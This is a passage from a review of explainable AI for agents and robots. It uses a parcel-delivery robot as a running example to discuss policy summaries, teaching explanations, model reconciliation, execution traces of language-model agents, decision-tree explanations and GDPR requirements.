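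The written explanations are more informative. Of 25 participants who had to explain themselves, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and rewards, and only 2 mainly copied what they had seen. The usual assumption about learners was therefore right for most of this group. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found that people reconstruct policies differently in different contexts. Their simulations also showed that examples chosen for one kind of learner work less well for another, as happened with the colleague who added up people and battery.

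Learners can also find their own cases. *Development and Evaluation of Exploratory Experiences to Facilitate Reasoning About Robotic Systems* (Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues, 2023) describes exercises that guided people through making robot technology fail. In a tabletop model of a hospital, for example, participants saw that the robot cannot tell apart two corridors with the same laser readings. They then predicted which new situations would cause failures, explained why and chose a fix. The exercise improved their understanding of navigation failures, and the hands-on version worked better than videos, although the experimenter's presence may have made people pay more attention. Participants were already good at predicting when a camera would fail to recognise an object, so they had less to learn about those failures.

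### Summaries of important situations

A complex agent may have no short rule for a set of examples to convey. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, instead show people what the agent does when its choice matters most. Their method uses Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a situation is the difference between the best and worst available actions:

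$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and calculates the importance of the situation at every step. It keeps the five most important situations, replacing the least important whenever it finds a better one. Viewers see each situation in a 40-step clip that includes the steps before and after it. Because the top five may all look alike, a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one in the summary and can replace only that one.

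Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that had trained on Ms. Pacman for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best and worst agents, possibly because the best one took more risks early in the game. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly between the two weakest agents were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version.

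Participants' confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In the first experiment, people chose correctly between the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out.

HIGHLIGHTS can leave out the decision boundary. Suppose the parcel robot has plenty of battery and picks the quicker route, estimating 85 seconds for the longer route (L) and 30 seconds plus 10 per person for the corridor. It switches to L at 6 people, as before. With 5 or 6 people, the routes differ by only 5 seconds, so these situations have very low importance. The difference is 145 seconds with 20 people and 55 with an empty corridor. HIGHLIGHTS would favour these last two situations, but a viewer could learn from them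 only that the switch comes somewhere between 1 and 20 people. That may be enough to decide whether to use the robot, but it is little help in predicting which route it will take with 7 people.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) also points out that two agents' summaries may look alike even though one agent is much better overall, if both act similarly in the situations with high importance scores for both. These scores come from each agent's own Q-values, so a badly trained agent may not pick out the situations a person would want to see.

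*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers summaries of an agent's behaviour useful for visual tasks but unsuitable for agents such as personal assistants, whose inputs are not visual. *From Actions to Words* (2025) moves towards written summaries and uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study. For teams, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns against showing each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side, because the combination may not be what the team is most likely to do. In its study of 20 people, summaries designed to show coordination led to better answers about how the agents worked together.

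### Summaries compared with explanations of single decisions

Septon and colleagues compared HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition, a local method that divides a Q-value into the contributions of different rewards. For a simulated car, a bar chart could show how much of a lane change's value comes from changing lanes, from speed and from reaching the right-hand lane. The agent adds up these same contributions when it chooses an action, so the explanation is introspective.

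Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS situations or randomly sampled ones, with or without the bar charts, and judged which of two rewards each agent valued more. After screening, the driving experiment had 127 participants and the Pacman experiment had 159. The bar charts improved accuracy in both. HIGHLIGHTS videos led to higher accuracy than random videos only in Pacman, and combining HIGHLIGHTS with the charts did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with charts of random situations.

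Combining HIGHLIGHTS with charts may have helped participants when an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and charts, 44% with random situations and charts, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS videos alone and 18% with random videos alone. However, the confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap considerably.

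Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have suited the task too well, since they show almost exactly what participants had to judge. In an earlier study by Huber and colleagues, adding saliency maps to summaries had helped little. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who equates local explanations with justifications, because participants learned an agent's general priorities better from a few explanations of single decisions than from videos chosen to represent its strategy.

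### Teaching chess grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the program that human players lack and to teach these ideas to grandmasters.

They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. They then searched for a direction v in the network's activations such that, at every step, v·z was greater for the preferred sequence's activations z than for those of the alternatives. The search favoured directions that involved few neurons. Each direction was a candidate concept, and other positions where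 it separated good sequences from bad ones served as examples.

The next stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions. A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could.

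The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
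| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. In one puzzle, one grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the four after studying.

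An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the test measured how well the grandmasters could predict the agent in new positions. This tested teaching directly, but with only four people and no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely look for such moves. They also acknowledge that it isn't immediately clear what their example puzzles have in common. By studying the examples, the grandmasters may therefore have learned something that nobody could yet put into words.

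### Persuasion without understanding

Mueller and colleagues accept that an explanation can aim to persuade, but only by helping people understand how the AI works and what mistakes it can make. A justification can persuade people without giving them that understanding. For example, "The corridor was crowded" may reassure the person waiting for a parcel even when the people counter has mistaken coat stands for people.

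Recent experiments on AI advice support this concern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding natural-language explanations increased how often participants followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. They corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The effect appeared to taper off when explanations were extremely persuasive.

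Introspective explanations can have this effect too. In *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), participants watched three robots carry out identical actions to fetch food for stranded explorers. One robot gave reasons for its actions, another only described them, and the third displayed the numbers that determined them. People with and without a background in AI trusted the numbers more than was warranted, and those with the background were more prone to do so. Ehsan and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that explanations can make people trust a system even when they contain no justification.

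*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports earlier findings that explanations can stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested fact-checking explanations that extracted relevant evidence and described how it supported the AI's verdict. Participants who saw these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than those who received no explanation, whereas high-level summaries had misled people in earlier studies. The paper cautions that an explanation built on cherry-picked evidence could still be highly persuasive. For the parcel robot, "I counted 8 people" is a better justification than "it was crowded" because anyone standing in the corridor can check it.

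These experiments concern explanations of individual pieces of advice and don't compare those explanations with teaching explanations, so they can't show that teaching would reduce over-reliance. Teaching explanations can also mislead. For example, "it tends to go round crowds" is misleading when the battery is low.

Many people, such as the person waiting for a parcel, also don't need a general explanation. Sheh and Monteath expect people to demand either the true reason for a decision or some understanding of what the system will do more generally in forensic and compliance work, depending on the case. An investigator may at first ask only why the robot blocked a fire exit, but deciding whether it can go back to work also requires understanding how it behaves in general.

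## What has to be explained when an agent acts over many steps?

Suppose the parcel robot makes two trips in one morning. At 9:00 there are 8 people in the corridor and the robot's battery is at 35%, so it takes the longer route, L, which uses 10 percentage points of charge instead of the 3 the corridor would have used. At 9:20 there are 9 people in the corridor and the battery is at 25%, so the robot takes the corridor, S, gets stuck in the crowd and delivers the parcel late.

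An introspective justification of the 9:20 trip is "9 people is at least 6, but 25% is below 30%, so the rule gave S". This explains the decision but not the low battery, which was caused by the detour at 9:00. If the robot had used the corridor then, it would have had 32% left at 9:20 and would have gone round the crowd. The robot followed its rule correctly both times, so checking each decision separately will reveal no fault.

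Sheh and Monteath allow a justification to cover a group of decisions, but they mostly discuss single decisions. In a sequence, an agent's actions help create the situations it meets later, and a mistake can take a while to show. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in perception that restricts the agent's reasoning two steps later, influences its choice of tool after four steps and causes a visible failure only after seven. Many agents also carry information from step to step. This may include goals, a plan, beliefs about things they can no longer observe and memories of earlier runs, and an explanation of their behaviour may need to include any of these.

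### Explainable agency

In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) use the term explainable agency for an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. They concentrate on agents that receive instructions, carry them out with little or no interaction and account for their actions afterwards. Their example is a military robot that returns from a mission, gives a summary report and answers its supervisor's questions. They expect accounting for actions afterwards to be far harder than explaining individual choices as they arise, as a recommender system does.

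Langley and colleagues require an agent to have four abilities. It must explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each. It must report what it did at the appropriate level of detail. It must explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. It must also put all this in terms familiar to people, such as beliefs, goals and activities. In 2017, they knew of no system that could do all four.

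These abilities depend on what the agent stores while it works. Langley and colleagues call for an episodic memory, which records the states, actions and values the agent considered, its reasons for choosing one option over another, and any unexpected events that made it change its plan. A robot that saves only the route it took cannot look up the routes it rejected. It could plan the trip again and list the alternatives, but if its map has changed since, the list may not match the routes it originally considered.

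### Data-driven and goal-driven explanation

Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, distinguish data-driven from goal-driven explanation. Data-driven explanation relates a black-box model's output to the data it received, as a saliency map does. In goal-driven explanation, which they also call explainable agency, agents and robots explain their behaviour to lay users. People tend to interpret a robot's behaviour as if it had beliefs and intentions, so they may make up a wrong explanation if the robot offers none.

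The researchers collected 303 papers and kept the 62 that contributed directly to goal-driven explanation between 2008 and 2018. Transparency motivated 28 of these papers and trust more than 20, while education motivated only four and debugging three. A paper could count under several motivations. Sheh was an author of two of the three debugging papers, so the 2018 scheme's emphasis on tracing faults was unusual in this field.

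Few papers aimed to educate users, but more offered teaching explanations. Anjomshoae and colleagues also sorted the papers by the categories Sheh proposed in 2017, and counted 13 with teaching explanations and only 4 with post-hoc ones. Those categories treated teaching as an alternative to the introspective kinds, so we can't tell from the counts how many of the teaching explanations were also introspective. About a third of the papers included no evaluation.

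### Goals and beliefs

The same action can be explained by a belief or by a goal. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a boy who opened a window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. An agent that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs and goals can log them and later select explanations from the log.

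Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, tested such explanations with 468 people in the UK. Participants read about 28 actions by a domestic robot, each with one explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how useful the explanation was for understanding the action. When the robot prepared a meal, for example, the belief explanation was that a usual mealtime was near. Other explanations gave the robot's goal, gave both the belief and the goal, or just restated the action. Each participant rated seven explanations of each kind, so totals for each kind could range from 7 to 49.

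| Explanation | Median total |
|---|---|
| Belief and goal | 42 |
| Belief only | 38 |
| Goal only | 36 |
| Restated action | 20 |

The difference between beliefs and goals was not statistically significant. Combined explanations did best, as the researchers had predicted, since they contain the most information. But the study measured how useful people found the explanations, not whether the explanations helped them predict what the robot would do. In the earlier experiments with heatmaps and saliency maps, many people felt confident about agents they could not predict.

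A goal explanation can be introspective for one agent and post-hoc for another. Suppose the parcel robot explains its detour with "I wanted to arrive sooner". Its rule contains two thresholds and no goal, and it never estimates an arrival time. The developers wanted quick deliveries, so a model explanation could truthfully mention that aim as the reason for the threshold of 6 people. But the sentence is a rationalisation when used to explain how the robot chose today's route. The same sentence would be introspective for a robot that estimates the time for both routes and takes the quicker one. Sado and colleagues call agents that plan "deliberative" and agents that respond directly to the situation, like the parcel robot, "reactive".

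### Model reconciliation

A complete account of a long plan can contain far more than the user needs. In model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017, a planner compares its own model of the task with its estimate of the user's model. It then gives the user only the information they need to see why the plan makes sense.

Suppose a version of the parcel robot plans its rounds. At 11:50 it has two parcels to deliver, one to the ground floor and one to the third floor. It goes to the third floor first, although the ground-floor room is closer. The lift closes at noon, the robot's battery is at 70% and the third-floor parcel is heavy. The building manager, who would have delivered the closer parcel first, thinks that the lift runs all day, the battery is full and the third-floor parcel is light.

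The ground-floor delivery takes 15 minutes, so doing it first would bring the robot to the lift at 12:05, five minutes after it closes. Once the manager knows the closing time, the robot's order is clearly the right one. Correcting the other two mistakes would not change which order looks best, so the robot needs to say only "the lift closes at noon".

In general, the planner looks for the smallest set of corrections E that makes its plan π optimal in the user's model M:

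$$\min_{E}\,|E| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi, M+E)=\min_{\pi'} C(\pi', M+E)$$

Here C is the cost of a plan, M + E is the user's model after the corrections, and π′ ranges over all possible plans. Every correction in E has to be true in the planner's own model.

The result depends on how well the planner estimates what the user believes. If the manager knows about the lift but thinks the ground-floor delivery takes 5 minutes, "the lift closes at noon" will not help. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024) reviews 22 methods. At least two of them compare the robot's model with the user's, one in a simulated space-robotics task.

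Model reconciliation fits within Sheh and Monteath's existing scheme. The remark about the lift is an introspective attribute justification, provided the planner used the closing time to order the deliveries. The user's beliefs only determine which part of the explanation the robot gives.

### Traces of language-model agents

Many current agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a calendar, a web search or another machine. Suppose one of these agents dispatches the parcel robot, and someone asks the agent to send a parcel to the 10:00 budget meeting. The agent's execution trace is the log of what it did and what the tools returned.

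| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the calendar for budget meetings at 10:00 | Budget planning, Room 120; budget review, Room 310 |
| 2 | Write a note | "Budget meeting: Room 310" |
| 3 | Check the robot | Battery at 70% |
| 4 | Send the robot to Room 310 | Robot arrives |
| 5 | Request a signature | Nobody there is expecting a parcel |

The agent made its mistake at step 2, when it picked one of two meetings without asking which one the sender meant, but the failure did not become visible until step 5.

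*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution scores with diagnosis from traces. Its first task, classifying job advertisements as IT or non-IT, suits attribution. Slight changes to the inputs left the ranking of influential words fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 for a simple linear classifier and 0.61 for a neural network.

They then collected traces from two agents. One used OpenAI's o4-mini for 50 airline customer-service tasks, and the other used GPT-4.1 for 33 web-based tasks. GPT-5 was given each trace, but not whether the run had succeeded, and flagged violations of six criteria, such as choosing the right tool and keeping track of the current state.

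On the airline tasks, the judge flagged inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. However, the judge flagged invalid tool calls more often in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%). On the web tasks, it flagged a poor choice of tool in 48.4% of failed runs and in no successful ones, but only two runs had succeeded.

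The airline sample is small too. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the paper's table of overall results lists 22 failures and 28 successes. The flags show only that poor state tracking and failure tend to occur together.

To test attribution on the same airline runs, the researchers reduced each run to its six flags, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and computed SHAP scores for that model. Following the user's intent had the highest average score (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and valid tool calls (0.415). These scores explain the success predictor, not the agent. They cannot identify the step where a run went wrong, because the flags contain no information about steps.

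The experiment therefore doesn't establish the paper's broader claim that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose such failures. To show this, the researchers would have had to apply attribution to the agent's own choices, such as which tool to use at a particular step. They accept that this could be informative if the explanation also included the available options and the agent's state at that point.

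### Finding the step that went wrong

It isn't easy to find a mistake by reading a trace. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a single early decision can make a run of hundreds of steps fail, and that identifying this decision may take considerable expertise. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) proposed three ways for a language model to search a trace. The model can read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time until it finds a mistake, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining trace contains the mistake.

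Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted 12 models to find the decisive step in failed runs in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. In runs averaging 9 steps, the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was right 52% of the time. In runs averaging 29 steps, the best was Claude Opus 4.8, at 39%. Identifying which of several cooperating agents had made the mistake was easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 82% of the longer runs.

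Models may contain more information about the mistake than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven smaller models. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the decisive step in 48% of the shorter runs, whereas the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the classifiers had learned from labelled examples.

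### Explaining a trace to users

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning traces into explanations for ordinary users. The method divides the user's goal into requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent treats a requirement as settled in its next action and whether the trace contains evidence for that requirement, either in the agent's own text or in a tool's output. The method labels a requirement "ungrounded" if the agent treats it as settled without either kind of evidence.

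In the dispatcher's run, the agent treats the location of the meeting as settled when it sends the robot to Room 310. The agent's note supports this, but the calendar doesn't, because it lists two meetings. The method would probably label the requirement "self-grounded" and count the agent's behaviour as consistent with the evidence. The method isn't meant to judge whether the room is right, but an auditor could see from the label that the choice of room rests only on the agent's note.

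For 32 traces, human annotators wrote reports in the same format from the original logs. Under strict scoring, the method's reports reproduced 82% of the annotated entries on average, compared with 6% for a language model that filled in the whole format from a single prompt. The researchers also asked the model to explain the raw traces directly. Human raters considered 73% of these explanations reasonably complete but 46% plainly unfaithful to the trace. An automated judge approved the overall quality of 83% of them, while humans approved 22%.

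In other work from 2026, Zhu and colleagues set out what explanations of whole systems need to include. Someone investigating a failure may need to know how the system divided the task and why it changed its plan. They may also need to know which agent called which tool, which memories the system stored, retrieved or ignored, and whether one agent misunderstood another. Few deployed systems log their reasoning, intermediate states and internal messages in this much detail.

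Zhu and colleagues also argue that Shapley values cannot sensibly divide credit among a system's components. The calculation requires results for every subset of components, but a planner that receives no perceptions has no input, so most subsets are meaningless or fail trivially. This is a good objection to scoring components, but it does not rule out using Shapley values to score the inputs to a single choice.

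*From Models to Systems* (Roth, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) calls for explanations of which tools a system uses, how it uses them, and how execution traces causally influence its behaviour. Explaining that influence requires more than the traces themselves.

### Source, depth and scope of a trace

The dispatcher's log contains every call, result and note. Ordinary software passed the room number from the agent's call to the robot, so "the robot went to Room 310 because the call specified Room 310" is an introspective explanation. But a language model chose Room 310 at step 2, and for that choice the log contains only the model's input and output. Anyone with the log could construct an explanation from these, so it would be post-hoc by Sheh and Monteath's definition. If the model wrote out its reasoning, the log includes that too, but the experiments with hints showed that written reasoning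 can omit the factor that changed the model's answer.

Investigators can learn more by replaying the step with the two calendar entries swapped. If the agent now chooses Room 120, it may simply be choosing the last meeting on the list. They would have to repeat the test, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The result would be an attribute-use explanation, which the log could not provide, though it would still be post-hoc.

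A log can thus be introspective about the system and post-hoc about the model inside it. A developer can keep a promise of "a complete record of every action" without anyone finding out why the agent picked the wrong meeting. Even the introspective part needs work before people can use it. Vineis and colleagues found that a trace and its instructions could exceed 250,000 tokens, and a printout of that length is much like the "Execution" explanations that Sheh and Monteath reject.

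A trace normally has attribute depth, because it covers the run and not the training. Memory complicates this. Suppose the dispatcher saved a note last month that "budget meeting" means the meeting in Room 310, and retrieved it today. An explanation that mentions this note resembles the service robot's answer about Fred, which Sheh and Monteath classify as a model explanation. Notes from earlier runs belong in the same class, since they change how the agent will behave, much as training does. A note from the current run is better treated as an input.

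People can use a trace of one run to explain what happened in it, and patterns across many runs to learn how the agent generally behaves. The dispatcher's log can help explain why one parcel went to the wrong room. Knowing that the dispatcher usually picks the last meeting on the list would also help people predict where it will send the next parcel.

### A fourth dimension or a new object?

The existing dimensions of source, depth and scope can classify explanations of a whole run as well as those of a single step. The classification therefore doesn't need an expanded scope, which is how Chaduvula and colleagues describe the move from single decisions to trajectories, or a fourth dimension for how many steps an explanation covers.

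The parcel robot's morning can be treated as one large decision, whose inputs are the battery level at 9:00 and the two crowds, and whose output is a pair of routes. With crowds of 8 and then 9 people, the robot takes S twice if its battery starts below 30%, L and then S if it starts between 30% and 39%, and L twice if it starts at 40% or more. "With 40% at the start, it would have gone round both crowds" is an attribute-use explanation of the morning, and it is introspective about the robot's choices because it uses the actual rule. The 40% is the rule's 30% threshold plus the 10 points of battery that the first detour uses, and does not appear in the rule itself.

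The steps of a run can cause one another, whereas a group of decisions may be unconnected, which is one reason to want a fourth dimension. Justifying each of the robot's trips separately leaves out the detour's effect on the battery. But those justifications explain two choices of route, while the account of the morning explains how the first choice led to the second. The difference is in what is being explained, and that would still have to be specified if a fourth dimension were added.

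When an agent acts over many steps, someone who asks for an explanation has to specify whether they mean a single step, the plan, a change of plan or the outcome of the run. If the system has several parts, they also have to specify which part's decisions they want explained. "Why did the parcel go to Room 310?" could be a question about the robot, which went where the dispatcher sent it, or about the language model that chose the room.

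## Which techniques can give which explanations, and what should a given use require?

Source, depth and scope can describe both the explanations an application needs and those a technique can supply. Sheh and Monteath show what several AI techniques can supply by placing them in a three-dimensional chart with one axis for each dimension. A technique can give every kind of explanation within the block that extends from the chart's lower left corner to the technique's position. They regard introspective teaching explanations at model depth as the most difficult kind, so the lower left corner presumably stands for post-hoc attribute justifications.

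If this picture is right, any technique that can give a harder kind of explanation can also give the easier kinds, so a developer needs to know only the hardest kind each technique can give. The scales of the axes are arbitrary, so the chart shows how techniques rank but not how far apart they are.

### Gaps in the blocks

The picture works for source, because a robot that can read its own rule can also count its trips, and so can say "it usually goes round crowds" as easily as any observer. The picture also works for attribute use and attribute identity, because "at least 6 people and at least 30% battery" identifies both inputs.

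Methods that trace a decision to training data, such as influence functions, can fail for depth because they list examples without showing which attributes the agent learned to use from them. Suppose the parcel robot has a microphone, and the noise in the corridor is always 46 decibels plus 2 for each person. The learner could have set its threshold on noise instead of the number of people. The six demonstrations, with 2, 3, 5, 7, 13 and 14 people, would have measured 50, 52, 56, 60, 72 and 74 decibels. The threshold would be 58, midway between the loudest S trip and the quietest L trip.

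Today's 8 people make 62 decibels, so this robot takes L too. Without Fred's trip, the one with 7 people, its threshold would be 64 decibels and it would take S. Leaving out any other demonstration doesn't change today's route. The robot that counts people gives the same results, so we can't use the list of influential trips to tell the two robots apart. But if someone runs a 70-decibel vacuum cleaner in an otherwise empty corridor, only the listening robot will make a detour.

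Sheh and Monteath could reply that such a list is not a model explanation, because it leaves out how the agent used its attributes. That reply preserves the blocks, but much of the current research on training data then has no place in the chart.

Scope leaves a similar gap, because a teaching explanation supplies justifications only if it is detailed enough to settle individual cases. A summary of the robot's most important situations might show it meeting 20 people and then meeting nobody, which doesn't explain why it took L today with 8 people. The complete rule does, because anyone can apply it to 8 people and 70% battery.

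It is safest for requirements to list every kind of explanation the application needs. A developer who promised only "explanations that go back to training" could keep that promise with a list of six trips, without mentioning people, noise or batteries.

### Decision trees and the boundary y = x

Sheh and Monteath claim that decision trees and similar rule-based techniques can give all eight combinations of source, depth and scope. People can use the path through the tree to justify one decision, and the whole tree to teach how the agent behaves. The calculations that choose each test during training can also show which rules matter most. Other branches show which rules might have applied if the case had been slightly different.

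The four combinations at model depth require more than the tree itself, so the claim is about trees with good records. If developers delete the parcel robot's demonstrations and keep only its rule, nobody can tell from the rule that the 6 lies midway between two particular trips.

It also depends on whether the tree's tests suit the concept it has learned. Sheh and Monteath give the example of the boundary y = x. In a square divided by this diagonal, points above the line belong to one class and points below it to another. A person can classify a point by checking only whether y is greater than x, but a decision tree that tests x and y separately can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

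Suppose the tree divides the square into n vertical strips of width 1/n, so the diagonal rises by 1/n within each strip. The tree can cut each strip once, horizontally, giving one label to everything above the cut and the other to everything below it. The error is smallest when the cut is halfway up the diagonal's rise in that strip. Each strip needs 2 leaves, the endpoints at which the tree gives an answer, so the whole tree needs 2n.

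The errors in each strip form two right-angled triangles between the diagonal and the cut. Their shorter sides are half the strip's width, 1/(2n), so each triangle has an area of 1/(8n²). Adding up both triangles in all n strips gives the total error:

$$n \times 2 \times \frac{1}{8n^2} = \frac{1}{4n}$$

An error of 1% requires 1/(4n) = 0.01, so n is 25 and the tree has 50 leaves. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes 500 leaves. The tree becomes more accurate as it grows, but none of its rules tests whether y is greater than x.

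With 25 strips, the tree misclassifies the point where x is 0.61 and y is 0.615. The point lies above the diagonal, but the strip from 0.60 to 0.64 has its cut at 0.62, so the tree classifies it as below. The rule "x is between 0.60 and 0.64 and y is less than 0.62" explains this decision briefly and accurately, and it also shows exactly where the tree went wrong.

Sheh and Monteath conclude that such a tree supports neither introspective nor teaching explanations on these attributes. Their conclusion about teaching is well supported, since someone would have to study dozens of rules to notice the diagonal. Their conclusion about introspection seems too strict for questions about one decision, because the three conditions are readable and the tree did apply them, even though they don't express the concept the developers wanted it to learn.

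Developers can remove this difficulty by adding the difference y − x as an attribute. The tree then needs one test and two leaves, and makes no errors. The same change would help a parcel robot that compares the crowds on its two routes. Whether a tree can serve as its own explanation therefore depends partly on the attributes people give it, which a chart of techniques cannot show.

### Neural networks in 2018 and now

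In 2018, Sheh and Monteath placed neural networks near the easy end of the scheme and said they mostly provide justifications that identify the important attributes. Some explanations from a DARPA research programme used information from inside the network, and Sheh and Monteath classed these as partly introspective justifications that described how attributes were used.

Even at the time, their placement was too cautious in one respect. Anyone who can run a network repeatedly on altered inputs can look for its decision boundaries, although this becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. This gives a post-hoc explanation of attribute use without requiring access to the network's weights.

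Later research has extended what networks can explain on every dimension, with important limits.

| Dimension | Usual placing in 2018 | Later progress | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Post-hoc, sometimes partly introspective | Anthropic traced how its model Claude adds two numbers | The tracing was incomplete |
| Depth | Attribute | Researchers trace behaviour to training examples | Predictions for agents that learn from their own actions can be weak |
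| Scope | Justification | Chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's ideas | There were only four of them and no comparison group |

Placing networks only at attribute depth and justification scope is therefore no longer accurate. But the evidence for each dimension comes from different networks and methods, so it doesn't put neural networks at the far corner of the chart. None of these studies produced an introspective account of how training gave a network its general behaviour. Each result also took a research project to obtain, so a developer who chooses a network for a new product can't count on repeating it.

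### Everyday service and forensic work

Sheh and Monteath apply the scheme to two uses. The first is a service robot explaining itself to someone it has surprised. The explanation should bring the person's idea of the robot closer to how it behaves, as in model reconciliation, and a post-hoc explanation at attribute depth is usually enough.

The robot can also reduce the need for explanations by behaving as people expect. If the corridor and the detour would take almost the same time, and the people who work there expect the robot to use the corridor, it could do so. Sheh and Monteath mention this possibility, which researchers call making behaviour more "explicable". Some trips would take a few seconds longer, but even a good explanation takes up someone's attention.

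Their second use is forensic and compliance work, which ranges from the safety of self-driving cars to privacy and ethics. The passage on its requirements swaps the names of depth and scope, but it evidently means that investigators need an introspective source, model depth, and either justification for questions about one decision or teaching for questions about what the system will do more generally.

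Sheh and Monteath advise extreme caution about using techniques that cannot readily meet these demands, because people would have to verify the system at least partly from statistics about its behaviour. They add that investigators may be the easiest audience to write for, because they have a strong interest in understanding the decision and will work through a list of thresholds that would annoy someone waiting for a parcel.

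Sorting applications into these two uses can be misleading, because the same robot can suddenly need to give forensic explanations instead of everyday ones. If the parcel robot hits somebody, a plausible explanation is no longer enough, and a better one would have to come from records the robot was already keeping.

### What European law requires

Sheh and Monteath's main legal example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice set out what this information must include.

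A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information Dun & Bradstreet supplied suggested that the customer's credit standing was very good, the opposite of the assessment's result. If so, the explanation the customer received did not match the decision.

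The Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A plausible story would not meet this standard, so the ruling supports Sheh and Monteath's view that explanations used for compliance must give the true reason. The court also ruled out giving people a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. Sheh and Monteath reject printouts of a program's memory for much the same reason.

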